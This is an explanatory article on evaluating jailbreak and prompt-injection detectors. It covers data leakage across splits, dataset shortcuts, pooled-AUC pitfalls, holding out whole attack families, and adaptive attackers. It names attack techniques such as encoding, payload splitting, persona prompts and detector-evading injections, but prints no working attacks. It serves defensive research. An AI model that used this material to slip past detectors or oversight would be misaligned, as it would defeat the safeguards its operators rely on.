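# Building test splits for AI defenses when attackers adapt

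## What a held-out score measures, and how an attacker changes it

Developers defend AI systems against misuse with programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, refusals trained into the model, or protective instructions placed before a user's text. To test such a defense, researchers usually collect attacks, keep some out of training, and count how many of those held-out attacks get through. The count estimates how well the defense will handle more attacks of the same kind. It can be a poor guide to how the defense will do after release, because attackers invent new methods and can study a defense before choosing how to attack it.

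Language models face two kinds of attack in particular. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from its user's task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, traces injections to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through one channel, so text that arrives as data can work as a command. It calls planted instructions indirect prompt injection because a third party carries out the attack and the user is often the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions.

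An attack family is a set of attacks that share a mechanism or origin, even if their wording differs. One family is role-play prompts, which ask the model to adopt a persona that ignores its rules. Attacks in other families encode the request in Base64, translate it into a less common language, or append a string of characters that a search algorithm has found to work.

A detector is a classifier that labels an input or output as an attack or benign. It typically computes a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors add protection, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target the detector too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

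### Training, validation and test sets

According to Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, machine learning depends on "one simple trick", which is to split the data into a training part and a test part. In practice there is usually a third part, a validation set. In an invented example, a company builds a detector to screen the prompts that users send to its chatbot. The company has 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 2,000 from each of five families. It shuffles them and assigns 8,000 to a training set, 1,000 to a validation set and 1,000 to a test set. It shuffles and splits benign prompts the same way, but only missed attacks matter for now.

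Engineers fit the detector's internal parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose which of several versions to keep and where to put the threshold. They use the test set only once, after making those choices. The test set is kept separate because the version that scores best on a sample does so partly by luck, and reusing that sample for the final score would overstate the detector's performance.

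The company's detector misses 20 of the 1,000 test attacks, or 2%. That figure is a fair estimate for future prompts if they are random draws from the same pool, because shuffling made the test prompts a random draw too and the detector was built without them. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) stresses that this procedure infers a model's error on new data rather than measuring it. The inference is sound when researchers control the sampling and draw test inputs independently from the population they care about. It then requires no assumptions about the model, which could be a neural network or a list of banned words.

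### How closely a test set fixes an error rate

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the precision of such an inference. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, derive it for a single fixed classifier. Write R for the true error rate and R̂ for the error rate on n independent test inputs. The chance that the two differ by ε or more is then limited:

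P( |R̂ − R| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that one will accept, and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69. With n = 1,000, dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.043. So 1,000 independent prompts are enough to estimate an error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points, and the company can conclude that its detector's true miss rate is below 6.3%. The margin is 13.6 points with 100 prompts and 1.4 points with 10,000. The inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it is loose when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation for 20 misses in 1,000 gives a narrower range of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%, under the same assumptions.

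The guarantee depends on those assumptions. One is that the classifier was final before anyone looked at the test results. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not automatically hold when the same sample is used to both fit and evaluate the classifier. Choosing the best of several classifiers on the test set causes a milder version of this problem. Bloch and colleagues show that with m candidates, ln m is added to the other logarithm under the square root. If the company had compared 20 versions on its test set, the margin would grow from 4.3 points to 5.8.

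The test prompts must also be independent of one another, and prompts in attack collections often are not. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a released set of jailbreaks whose prompts all share one underlying request and vary mainly in the suffix. Suppose the company's 1,000 test prompts were 50 templates with 20 rewordings each, and all rewordings of a template passed or failed together. The test would then contain only 50 independent observations, and the margin would be 19 points. Weaker dependence also widens the margin. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, cites work in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

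Finally, the test prompts must come from the same distribution as the inputs the company applies the result to. Collecting more prompts from the old source or shuffling them again doesn't make this assumption more likely to hold. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) split its pool a second time with new random seeds, and described this as a check on the split and "not a second population of jailbreaks".

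### Three ways attacks break the assumptions

**Test attacks are related to training attacks.** People who write jailbreaks borrow from one another, and programs generate hundreds of prompts from a single template. Shuffling puts these related prompts in both the training and test sets. If the company's 2,000 role-play prompts derive from 40 scripts, nearly every role-play prompt in the test set shares a script with prompts in the training set, and the detector can catch it by recognizing the script. The 2% miss rate is then correct for more prompts from those 40 scripts, but it is little guide to the miss rate on a new script. The difference can be large. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% on a split that withheld three attack types.

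**Later attacks differ from earlier ones.** Shuffling a collection before splitting it mixes old and new attacks, so the detector trains on some attacks that are newer than ones in its test set. After release, it faces only attacks from after its training. An evaluation captures vulnerability at one moment, as Vassilev and colleagues put it, and the assessment may change as new attacks appear. Attacks can change even if nobody is targeting the company's detector, because attackers may be targeting another product or writing for a newer model.

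**Attackers choose inputs in response to the defense.** The distribution of future attacks therefore depends on the detector, and nobody can sample from it before the detector exists. A miss rate is an average over a list of prompts, but an attacker has no reason to send the average prompt. Someone who finds one of the 20 prompts that the detector missed can send it again every day, and on that person's traffic the miss rate is 100%. The 2% was a correct estimate of the average, but the defender needed the miss rate on the prompts attackers would choose.

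For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defense to also try to break it. They concede that this is difficult and slow. When researchers do too little of it, new defenses often look very powerful and then quickly fail against attacks nobody had foreseen.

### Earlier warnings from computer security

Researchers ran into the same difficulties years before language models, when they applied machine learning to network intrusion and malware. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) collected ten recurring pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, and looked for them in 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, meaning training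 with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, meaning one that took too little account of attacks on the learning system itself.

Those figures include papers in which a pitfall was only partly present. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present: 60% for sampling bias, 57% for data snooping and only 17% for the threat model. The team picked the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random. Still, all 49 authors who answered the team's survey agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

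In one experiment by Arp and colleagues, a malware detector scored well partly because it had learned to tell app stores apart. They combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. DREBIN, a well-known detector, caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. The Google store's web address was among the five features that counted most toward classifying an app as harmless. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most apps in both datasets were harmless.

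The paper advised researchers to assume, in most cases, an adaptive adversary who targets the particular system and searches for its weaknesses, and to treat this part of an evaluation as "not an add-on but rather a mandatory component". *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a successor study on language models, suggests that this advice has spread slowly. It examined 72 security and software-engineering papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine pitfalls, some old and some new, and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they had. In a new version of an old pitfall, the test data may have been part of a language model's original training data. Model makers seldom document that data, so even a careful split of one's own data cannot rule out an overlap.

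### Three error rates behind one score

A reader who sees that a detector "misses 2% of held-out attacks" may interpret the figure as any of three quantities. The company can estimate all three, but each requires a different test.

The shuffled test set estimates a 2% error rate on more of the same attacks. This estimate is useful because it shows that training worked and because it applies to the many users who paste known jailbreaks from the internet without changing them. For AI benchmarks in general, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST (2026), similarly separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. But even the broader figure covers only similar questions, and a new attack method may not resemble the ones tested.

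To estimate the error on a new family, the company removes all 2,000 role-play prompts from its data, retrains the detector on the other four families, and tests it on the role-play prompts. The detector now misses 700 of them, or 35%. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses both a random split and withheld families. It treats the random split as a measure of how well a detector fits the collection, and calls the result on withheld families "the deployment-relevant number". That description is too strong if attackers adapt, because the people who wrote the withheld attacks had never seen the detector. The result on withheld families also doesn't have to be worse than the result on a random split. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector called AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks across four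 families, each withheld in turn. This may be because the detector is very general, or because the families are more alike than their names suggest.

To measure the detector's error against an attacker who searches for failures, the company has testers attack it. They get 100 forbidden requests and 50 tries at each, and after every try they learn whether the detector blocked the prompt. They count a request as a success only if some prompt gets past the detector and the chatbot then gives a usable answer, since a prompt too garbled for the model to follow is no threat. They succeed on 90 of the 100. Researchers can also automate such a search. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tests a prompt-injection detector separately for generalization and against adaptive attacks. Its adaptive attack adjusts the injected text both to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer and to lower the detector's confidence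 that something is wrong.

The same detector therefore has error rates of 2%, 35% and 90%. Part of the rise from 35% to 90% occurs because the 90% is measured per request and the other two rates per prompt. If an unskilled attacker's tries each have an independent 2% chance of passing the detector, the chance that at least one of k tries passes is 1 − 0.98^k, or 18% for 10 tries, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. Real tries are not independent. Near-copies of a blocked prompt will mostly fail too, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each refusal becomes more likely to succeed on later tries.

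An attack success rate therefore means little without the attack budget. This budget includes the number of tries, the time and computing power, and what the attacker sees after each try. The company's 90% applies to an attacker who gets 50 tries and learns whether each one was blocked. The rate could be far lower for an attacker whose account the company closes after three alarms, and higher for one who has a copy of the detector. Testers also have limited money and time, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can do.

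## How related attacks end up on both sides of a split

After shuffling, a test attack will usually have other versions of itself in the training set, even if only a few exist. Suppose a collection holds k versions of one jailbreak script, and 80% of all prompts go to training. The chance that a test version has none of the other k − 1 versions in training is about 0.2^(k−1). That is 20% for a script with two versions, 4% with three and 0.16% with five. This overlap is a form of leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the defense during training or tuning and inflates its score.

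### Copies, templates and repeated requests

Exact copies are the easiest related attacks to find. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shuffles nine jailbreak sources together before splitting them, then checks for overlap using MD5 hashes, short fingerprints computed from each text. The check found no text on both sides of the split. But changing a single character changes the hash, so the check would miss two versions of a script that differ only by a comma.

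Looser checks catch more related attacks. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) compared each candidate dataset with all the others of its class. A dataset failed if more than 5% of its prompts shared a run of 13 words with another dataset, or if more than 5% had a close paraphrase in another dataset. A model identified paraphrases by converting texts to vectors and measuring the distance between them. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, passed the shared-wording test but failed the paraphrase test. A paraphrase check can still miss a shared template if the text filling it is long and varied.

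Many jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and a wrapper around it, such as a role-play script, so two prompts can be related through either part. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies 12 attack methods to 808 requests, which gives 9,696 prompts. If these prompts were split randomly in half, all but about 1 in 2,000 test prompts would have another version of the same request in the training half. The paper instead splits the requests before wrapping them, and removes requests that appear in both of its source lists. This stops a detector from scoring well by recognizing requests, but the same wrappers can still appear on both sides.

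The jailbreak set mentioned earlier has the reverse problem, since its prompts all share one request. *Beyond AUROC* replaces it with 850 prompts that share an attack template but each make a different request, and tests the same requests with the attack suffix removed. A detector that reacts equally to both versions is responding to the harmful topic, not the attack. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which covers attacks that try to extract hidden text from a model, uses separate test sets for new hidden text, new attacks, and both at once. Comparing scores across these sets shows which kind of overlap a detector depends on.

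Both sides of a split can also come from the same generator even when they share no attack strings. BIPIA, a benchmark of malicious instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched the published training data of PIGuard, a public prompt-injection detector, and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs but no attack string from the test half. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign inputs, PIGuard caught 97.9% of injections drawn from both halves of BIPIA, 95.1% of those from the test half alone, and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent using tools.

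Liu attributes the small drop within BIPIA to the common origin of the two halves, whose attacks are inserted into the same kinds of content. In addition, 31% of BIPIA's clean emails had leaked into PIGuard's training data. The collapse on AgentDojo is also partly due to its inputs, which are structured records that look little like emails. Still, no one could have predicted that collapse from the 95.1% alone.

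### A 25-point gap with several causes

The 100% and 75.5% quoted earlier come from Mirza Akhi's *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (November 2026), which gives enough detail to investigate the difference. Akhi built 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. About 3,400 of them start with one of 12 task templates, such as a request for a summary, followed by one of 48 short documents. Each of these prompts also has a benign or malicious instruction inside the document or after it.

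Three types of attack occur only in the test set of 1,229 prompts. Obfuscation encodes an instruction, for example in Base64 or as reversed text. Payload splitting divides an instruction between two variables for the model to reassemble. Multilingual attacks have only eight examples. Together, the three types make up 488 of the 811 test attacks.

Under each split, Akhi trained the same classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 language model, three times with different random seeds. On the random split, which held out 10% of the training pool, the classifier scored 100% in all three runs. On the test set with withheld types, it averaged 75.5%, while a rule that called every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

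In the random split, 70.1% of held-out rows had the same first 50 characters as some training row. Akhi says this may have contributed to the perfect score. The shared openings alone probably did not reveal which prompts were malicious, because benign and malicious prompts use the same task templates. But they show that the held-out rows contained little new text.

Besides new attack types, the harder split had new documents, attack lines and benign instructions, and a higher share of attacks, so the gap of almost 25 points doesn't measure the effect of the new types alone. Akhi's results by category, from a repeat of the experiment that averaged 75.3%, give a rough breakdown of the errors. They imply about 303 errors per run. About 269 were missed attacks, all from the withheld types, and 245 of those were obfuscated prompts. The other 35 or so were false alarms on harmless instructions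 inside documents, such as a request to correct a due date. The classifier caught every attack of the types it knew, even though their wording and documents were new. Most of the gap therefore came from one unfamiliar type, obfuscated prompts, and the new benign material added some false alarms.

In a further experiment, Akhi moved 24 of the withheld attacks into training, 15 obfuscated and 9 split. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of those two types and all the benign test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 48 or 120 attacks did no better. The amount of other training data also made little difference. A classifier trained on a quarter of that data scored 76.2% on the full test, compared with 75.5% for one trained on all of it.

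Those 24 prompts were about 0.6% of the training set. If so few are enough to make an unknown attack type familiar, then a random split of any pool with a few hundred attacks per family will test only familiar families. A handful of mislabeled or overlooked examples left in the training set could also spoil a test meant to withhold a family.

Akhi checked whether the classifier had simply memorized the templates of the 24 added examples. In a separate run, the test attacks shared no introductory phrase, encoding, connecting phrase or variable names with those examples. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the classifier caught every attack, so it had learned more than the templates. But it had not learned to recognize malicious intent. On harmless prompts written in encodings new to it, the share it labeled correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The added examples had taught it to treat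 encoded text as an attack, and its training data contained no counterexamples.

### When the source gives away the label

Researchers often build training data by combining public datasets, each with its own typical format, length and vocabulary. If a dataset contains only attacks, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. A detector can learn that text laid out like an old business email is benign and that a request for a secret password is malicious, much as the malware detector described earlier learned to tell app stores apart. Test prompts chosen at random from the same data share these features, so the detector can rely on them in the test too.

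In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. With two that share a system prompt merged into one, six datasets were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. The published counts imply that a rule that gave every prompt its dataset's more common label would be right about 90% of the time without using the prompt's text.

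Fomin's detectors are linear probes. Each is a simple classifier (here logistic regression) that turns a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt, into a score. Fomin evaluated the probes in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for each dataset.

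The main measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input:

AUC = (attack–benign pairs in which the attack scores higher) / (all attack–benign pairs)

Ties count as half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every benign input gets 1. Fomin's results for the four language models follow.

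| Language model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the gap Fomin reports.) For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe misranked 0.4% of pairs in cross-validation and 8.8% under LODO.

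Six of the datasets have official test sets. Fomin used them to compare accuracy on new prompts from a source included in training with accuracy when that whole source was left out. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, LODO | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
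| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little, but the large gaps matter in practice. The probe's miss rate on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password, rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Its false alarm rate on Enron, a dataset of ordinary business emails, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

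Neither the cross-validation score nor the type of attack was enough to predict these results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, yet under LODO the Llama probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. The Llama probe also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool responses, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) splits can also leave related attacks in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, average accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1%, but it fell to 44.6% when both were held out together, so training on each had improved accuracy on the other. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, had exact copies in other datasets. Holding out one dataset leaves those copies in the training data, and Fomin expects that removing them would make the gap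 larger.

### Do dataset shortcuts explain the gap?

A shortcut, in this setting, is a feature that helps a detector only because of which datasets are in its training data. Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept. A probe trained on these features gives each feature j a coefficient w_j, and Fomin's retention metric records how far that coefficient shrinks when a dataset is missing:

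r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j^(−i) is the coefficient after training without dataset i. A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means it depends on one dataset, and a negative value means its coefficient changes sign. One feature that fired much more often on malicious prompts than on benign prompts kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

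Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were for Gemma-3-27B. Changing the cutoff to 0.3 would lower the Llama share to 14%, and changing it to 0.7 would raise it to 56%.

Other evidence fits the shortcut explanation. A classifier trained on the same features identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But a probe that could identify the source didn't necessarily rely on it. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, AUC fell by only 0.1 point. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

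That removal test may be weaker than it looks. The paper's discussion describes the 0.1 point as a change in AUC over all pooled predictions, but its appendix describes an average of AUCs computed within each mixed dataset. The values, 0.867 before and 0.866 after, fit the appendix, since the pooled AUC for this type of probe was 0.838. Within one dataset, a feature that merely marks the source shifts the scores of attacks and benign prompts in the same direction, so removing it would hardly change their order. The average could stay the same even if such features did a lot of harm across datasets.

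In another experiment, Fomin removed more, deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 when 16 random directions were deleted. It should have stayed the same or improved if the deleted directions had carried only information about the source. The effect varied widely across datasets, from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of planted instructions, to a drop of 34.4 on InjecAgent. The signals that identify a source seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a detector can't simply discard the source signals. Six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, changed the result by one point or less.

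Datasets with only one label don't fully explain the gap. It still averaged 12.5 points across the mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA because 95% of it is malicious. Part of the gap may not be an artifact, because Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it are the benchmark's only collections of password-extraction attacks. Holding them out therefore removes a type of attack as well as a format. LODO can't show whether a detector did worse because it relied on formatting or because it wasn't trained on that type of attack.

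### Pooling scores from different classifiers

LODO trains a new classifier for each held-out dataset, and Fomin computed the headline AUC by combining all their scores into one ranking. This can lower the AUC even if each classifier ranks its own test data well. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz give an example of four classifiers with separate AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%. Merging the scores gave an AUC of only 80%, because a middling score from one classifier could outrank a high score from another. Forman and Scholz recommend computing AUC for each classifier and averaging the results.

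The problem could be serious for LODO. The published dataset sizes imply that about 98% of the attack–benign pairs in Fomin's pooled AUC compare scores from two different classifiers. Cross-validation mixes classifiers too, but they all train on nearly the same blend of datasets, so their scores should be on similar scales. Fomin's LODO classifiers differed more, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. Averaging per-dataset AUCs would not have solved this, because a dataset with only one label has no attack–benign pairs and so has no AUC.

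Pooling probably adds to the gap but can't account for all of it. The accuracy losses in the dataset table involve no pooling, though some of them could be due to scores shifting relative to the fixed threshold. Ranking was also poor within BIPIA, where one classifier supplied all the scores and AUC was only 0.655.

Holding out a dataset can also distort results by changing the balance of labels in training. If the held-out dataset is all malicious, the classifier trains on a smaller share of attacks and may lean toward calling inputs benign. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, demonstrated the extreme case, in which each test set is a single example. On random data, where a fair evaluation would give an AUC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. They correct this by dropping a training example with the opposite label to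 the test example, which keeps the balance constant. In Fomin's benchmark, holding out Mosscap cuts the malicious share of training data from 47% to about 41%, but Fomin's logistic regression weighted the two labels equally, which should remove most of this effect.

A cleaner design holds out an attack and a benign example together and compares only their two scores, which come from the same classifier. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes the method for single examples. Narendra does the same with whole datasets. Six sources of direct attacks and four benign sources make 24 pairs to hold out, each giving an AUC from one classifier. The average AUCs for four language models ran from 0.88 to 0.93 on direct attacks and from 0.96 to 0.98 on planted instructions. Narendra doesn't report results for a random split, so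 we can't tell from these figures how much of Fomin's gap would remain under this design.

### Attack families a detector has already met

A language model may have seen the test data in its original training, however carefully a defender splits the data. A ready-made detector may also have trained on labeled examples of the same attack family, which is a more direct exposure. In an experiment by Evertz and colleagues, adding 20% of the test data to a model's fine-tuning data raised its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

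Akhi's study contains a possible case. The best score on its harder split, 93.6%, went to a public detector that Akhi had not trained at all, Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. It is a fine-tuned version of the same DeBERTa-v3 model that Akhi used. By category, the two detectors had opposite strengths:

| Attack type | Status in Akhi's split | Akhi's classifier | Protect AI's detector |
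|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | withheld | 18.2% | 100.0% |
| Payload splitting | withheld | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Instruction inside a document | in training | 100.0% | 78.9% |
| Instruction after a document | in training | 100.0% | 80.5% |

Obfuscation was held out of the training data for Akhi's classifier but not for Protect AI's. Protect AI says it trained its classifier on 22 public datasets, including "Prompt-Injection-Mixed-Techniques-2024", and on injections it wrote using research papers, security competitions and user feedback. In *Details of training dataset(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, a user called timesler asked what the data were. A maintainer replied that the company balances transparency and confidentiality, and pointed to the partial list.

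Akhi considers the result consistent with broader coverage of attack types in Protect AI's training, but nobody outside the company can check this. The detector classified only 12% of harmless encoded prompts correctly and flagged the rest as attacks. Akhi's own classifier also started flagging encoded text after training on the added examples. The detector's errors could mean that it was trained on encoded attacks but no harmless encoded text, or that it flags any input that looks unusual. Either way, the 93.6% isn't evidence that the detector handles attack types it has never seen.

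Training on an attack doesn't always raise a detector's score on it. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, as short standalone prompts. Liu then planted all 62 in product names that a simulated shopping agent would read. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs with instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of those with the nine it had not. The comparison is rough with only nine unseen instructions, but it gives no sign that training on the instructions helped PIGuard catch them in an unfamiliar format. Horizon-Labs scored best on both agent benchmarks among the 15 detectors Liu tested. It had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu searched its sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

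A search for copied strings can therefore mislead by finding an overlap that made no difference, as with InjecAgent, or by finding none when the detector has trained on attacks of the same design. Liu searched only for exact text, and only two of the 15 detectors had enough public training data to search. When the data are secret, dates can sometimes rule out exposure. Liu also tested a general-purpose Llama model whose training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release, so it could not have learned AgentDojo's injections from the benchmark. Used as a detector, it caught 55.3% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

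## Holding out whole attack families

If a split scatters each attack family across training and test, the score measures performance only on families the detector was trained on, as Akhi's and Fomin's experiments showed. To find out how a defense handles an unfamiliar kind of attack, developers have to keep every attack from a family on the same side of the split. They can define a family in several ways, each suited to a different question. The number of families they hold out also limits how much they can learn.

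### The procedure

1. Record where each attack came from: its dataset, its date, the person or program that wrote it, its template and the harmful request inside it. This is much harder to reconstruct after merging several sources.
2. Remove near-duplicates from the whole pool before splitting it. If two attacks are close but both worth keeping, put them in the same group.
3. Choose a grouping key, the property that decides which attacks belong together.
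4. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test. For leave-one-family-out testing, repeat the assignment until every family has served once as the test.
5. Hold out benign data that match the held-out attacks, such as ordinary uses of the same tool or harmless text in the same encoding.
6. Use only the validation families to choose the model version, the settings and the threshold. Run the test families once, after making those choices.

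Step 5 prevents a detector from scoring well just by flagging anything unfamiliar. That strategy would work if the test attacks all involved an email tool missing from the training data, while the benign test inputs came from tools that are in it. If the test also includes ordinary uses of the email tool, likewise held out of training, the strategy produces false alarms.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong, because the usual validation set is a random slice of the training data. Developers who tune on such a slice pick the version that best fits known attacks, which may not be the one that works best on new attacks. Both the validation and test families should be kept out of the training data, and the developers should not have seen the test families. A team with only four or five families can hardly spare enough for both sets, which is one reason to collect more families before collecting more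 attacks from the same families.

### What each grouping key tests

| Grouping key | What stays together | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Near-copies and rewordings of a text | Performance on new texts from known sources |
| Harmful request | Every attack that asks for the same thing | Performance on new requests made with known methods |
| Generator | Everything one program, model or person wrote | Performance on the output of a new attack tool |
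| Mechanism | All attacks that work in the same way | Performance on a new way of attacking |

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to judge whether a language model's response was harmful, and they grouped their data by prompt. The data came from 9,968 prompts sent to 16 language models with several attack techniques, which produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs, or about 57 per prompt. If they had split the pairs at random, nearly every prompt in the test set would also have appeared in training with another model's response. They instead kept all pairs from the same prompt in one of five folds and balanced the share of harmful responses across folds.

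For a final test, Jeon and colleagues set aside two outside benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate, whose 1,400 items yielded 42,899 responses from four models. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also supplied responses for training, although they describe this as a test on both new data and new models. The test also used the same four attack techniques as the training data. A good score would therefore show that a classifier can judge answers to new questions, but it would reveal little about how well the classifier handles new techniques.

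A split can withhold both attack methods and harmful requests, so that a defense is tested on new methods applied to new requests, but this leaves some data unused. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba and colleagues used such a split. They distinguish wrappers, which embed a request unchanged in a template, from rewriters, which paraphrase it. They trained on five wrappers and withheld six rewriters, plus the wrapper whose structure differed most from the others. Applying the five training methods to half of the 808 requests gave 2,020 training prompts. The other 2,828 prompts made from that half went unused because their methods were reserved for testing.

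Their defense changes a model's activations as it writes. On the withheld attacks, it offered a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than two similar methods for all four models they tested. The defense can learn only from prompts that contain the request word for word, so they couldn't train it on attacks that reword the request. This partly determined which attacks they withheld.

### Where one family ends

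Attack names are a poor guide to which attacks belong together. *Beyond AUROC* evaluates 12 jailbreak families, which fall into eight kinds by the paper's own description. Three of the 12 are versions of one persuasion technique written by different generators, and two others, PAIR and TAP, both use a language model to refine a prompt over many attempts. If a developer withheld one persuasion version and trained on the other two, the test would cover a new generator but not a new mechanism.

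Several of the methods in Assogba's study closely resemble each other. Five of the six rewriters are persuasion techniques, including an appeal to an expert and an appeal to an authority, and two of the five training wrappers are versions of a "developer mode" prompt. Because of this overlap, withholding all the rewriters together was a sound choice, but the seven withheld methods amount to about three new mechanisms.

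Developers can check whether two attack families are siblings by training a detector on one and testing it on the other. If the training greatly improves detection of the second family, the two are siblings for that detector. The check can become circular if a team uses its results to choose the grouping. If the team merges every pair with good transfer, only families that don't transfer remain separate, and its detector is sure to look bad. Keeping close siblings apart would make the detector look better than it is. Fixing the grouping before seeing any test scores is safer, as is reporting results under both a coarse grouping and a fine one.

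No single grouping of attacks suits every detector, because detectors measure different things. For example, a program that only counts how often a user rephrases a question may be unable to distinguish two jailbreaks whose text has nothing in common.

### When transfer succeeds and when it fails

This may explain the near-perfect result for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan and colleagues withheld four published attacks in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of one and 100% of the other three, with no false alarms. The attacks do differ in how they produce queries: one paraphrases, one optimizes queries against a stand-in model, one trains an attacking agent, and one mutates existing prompts.

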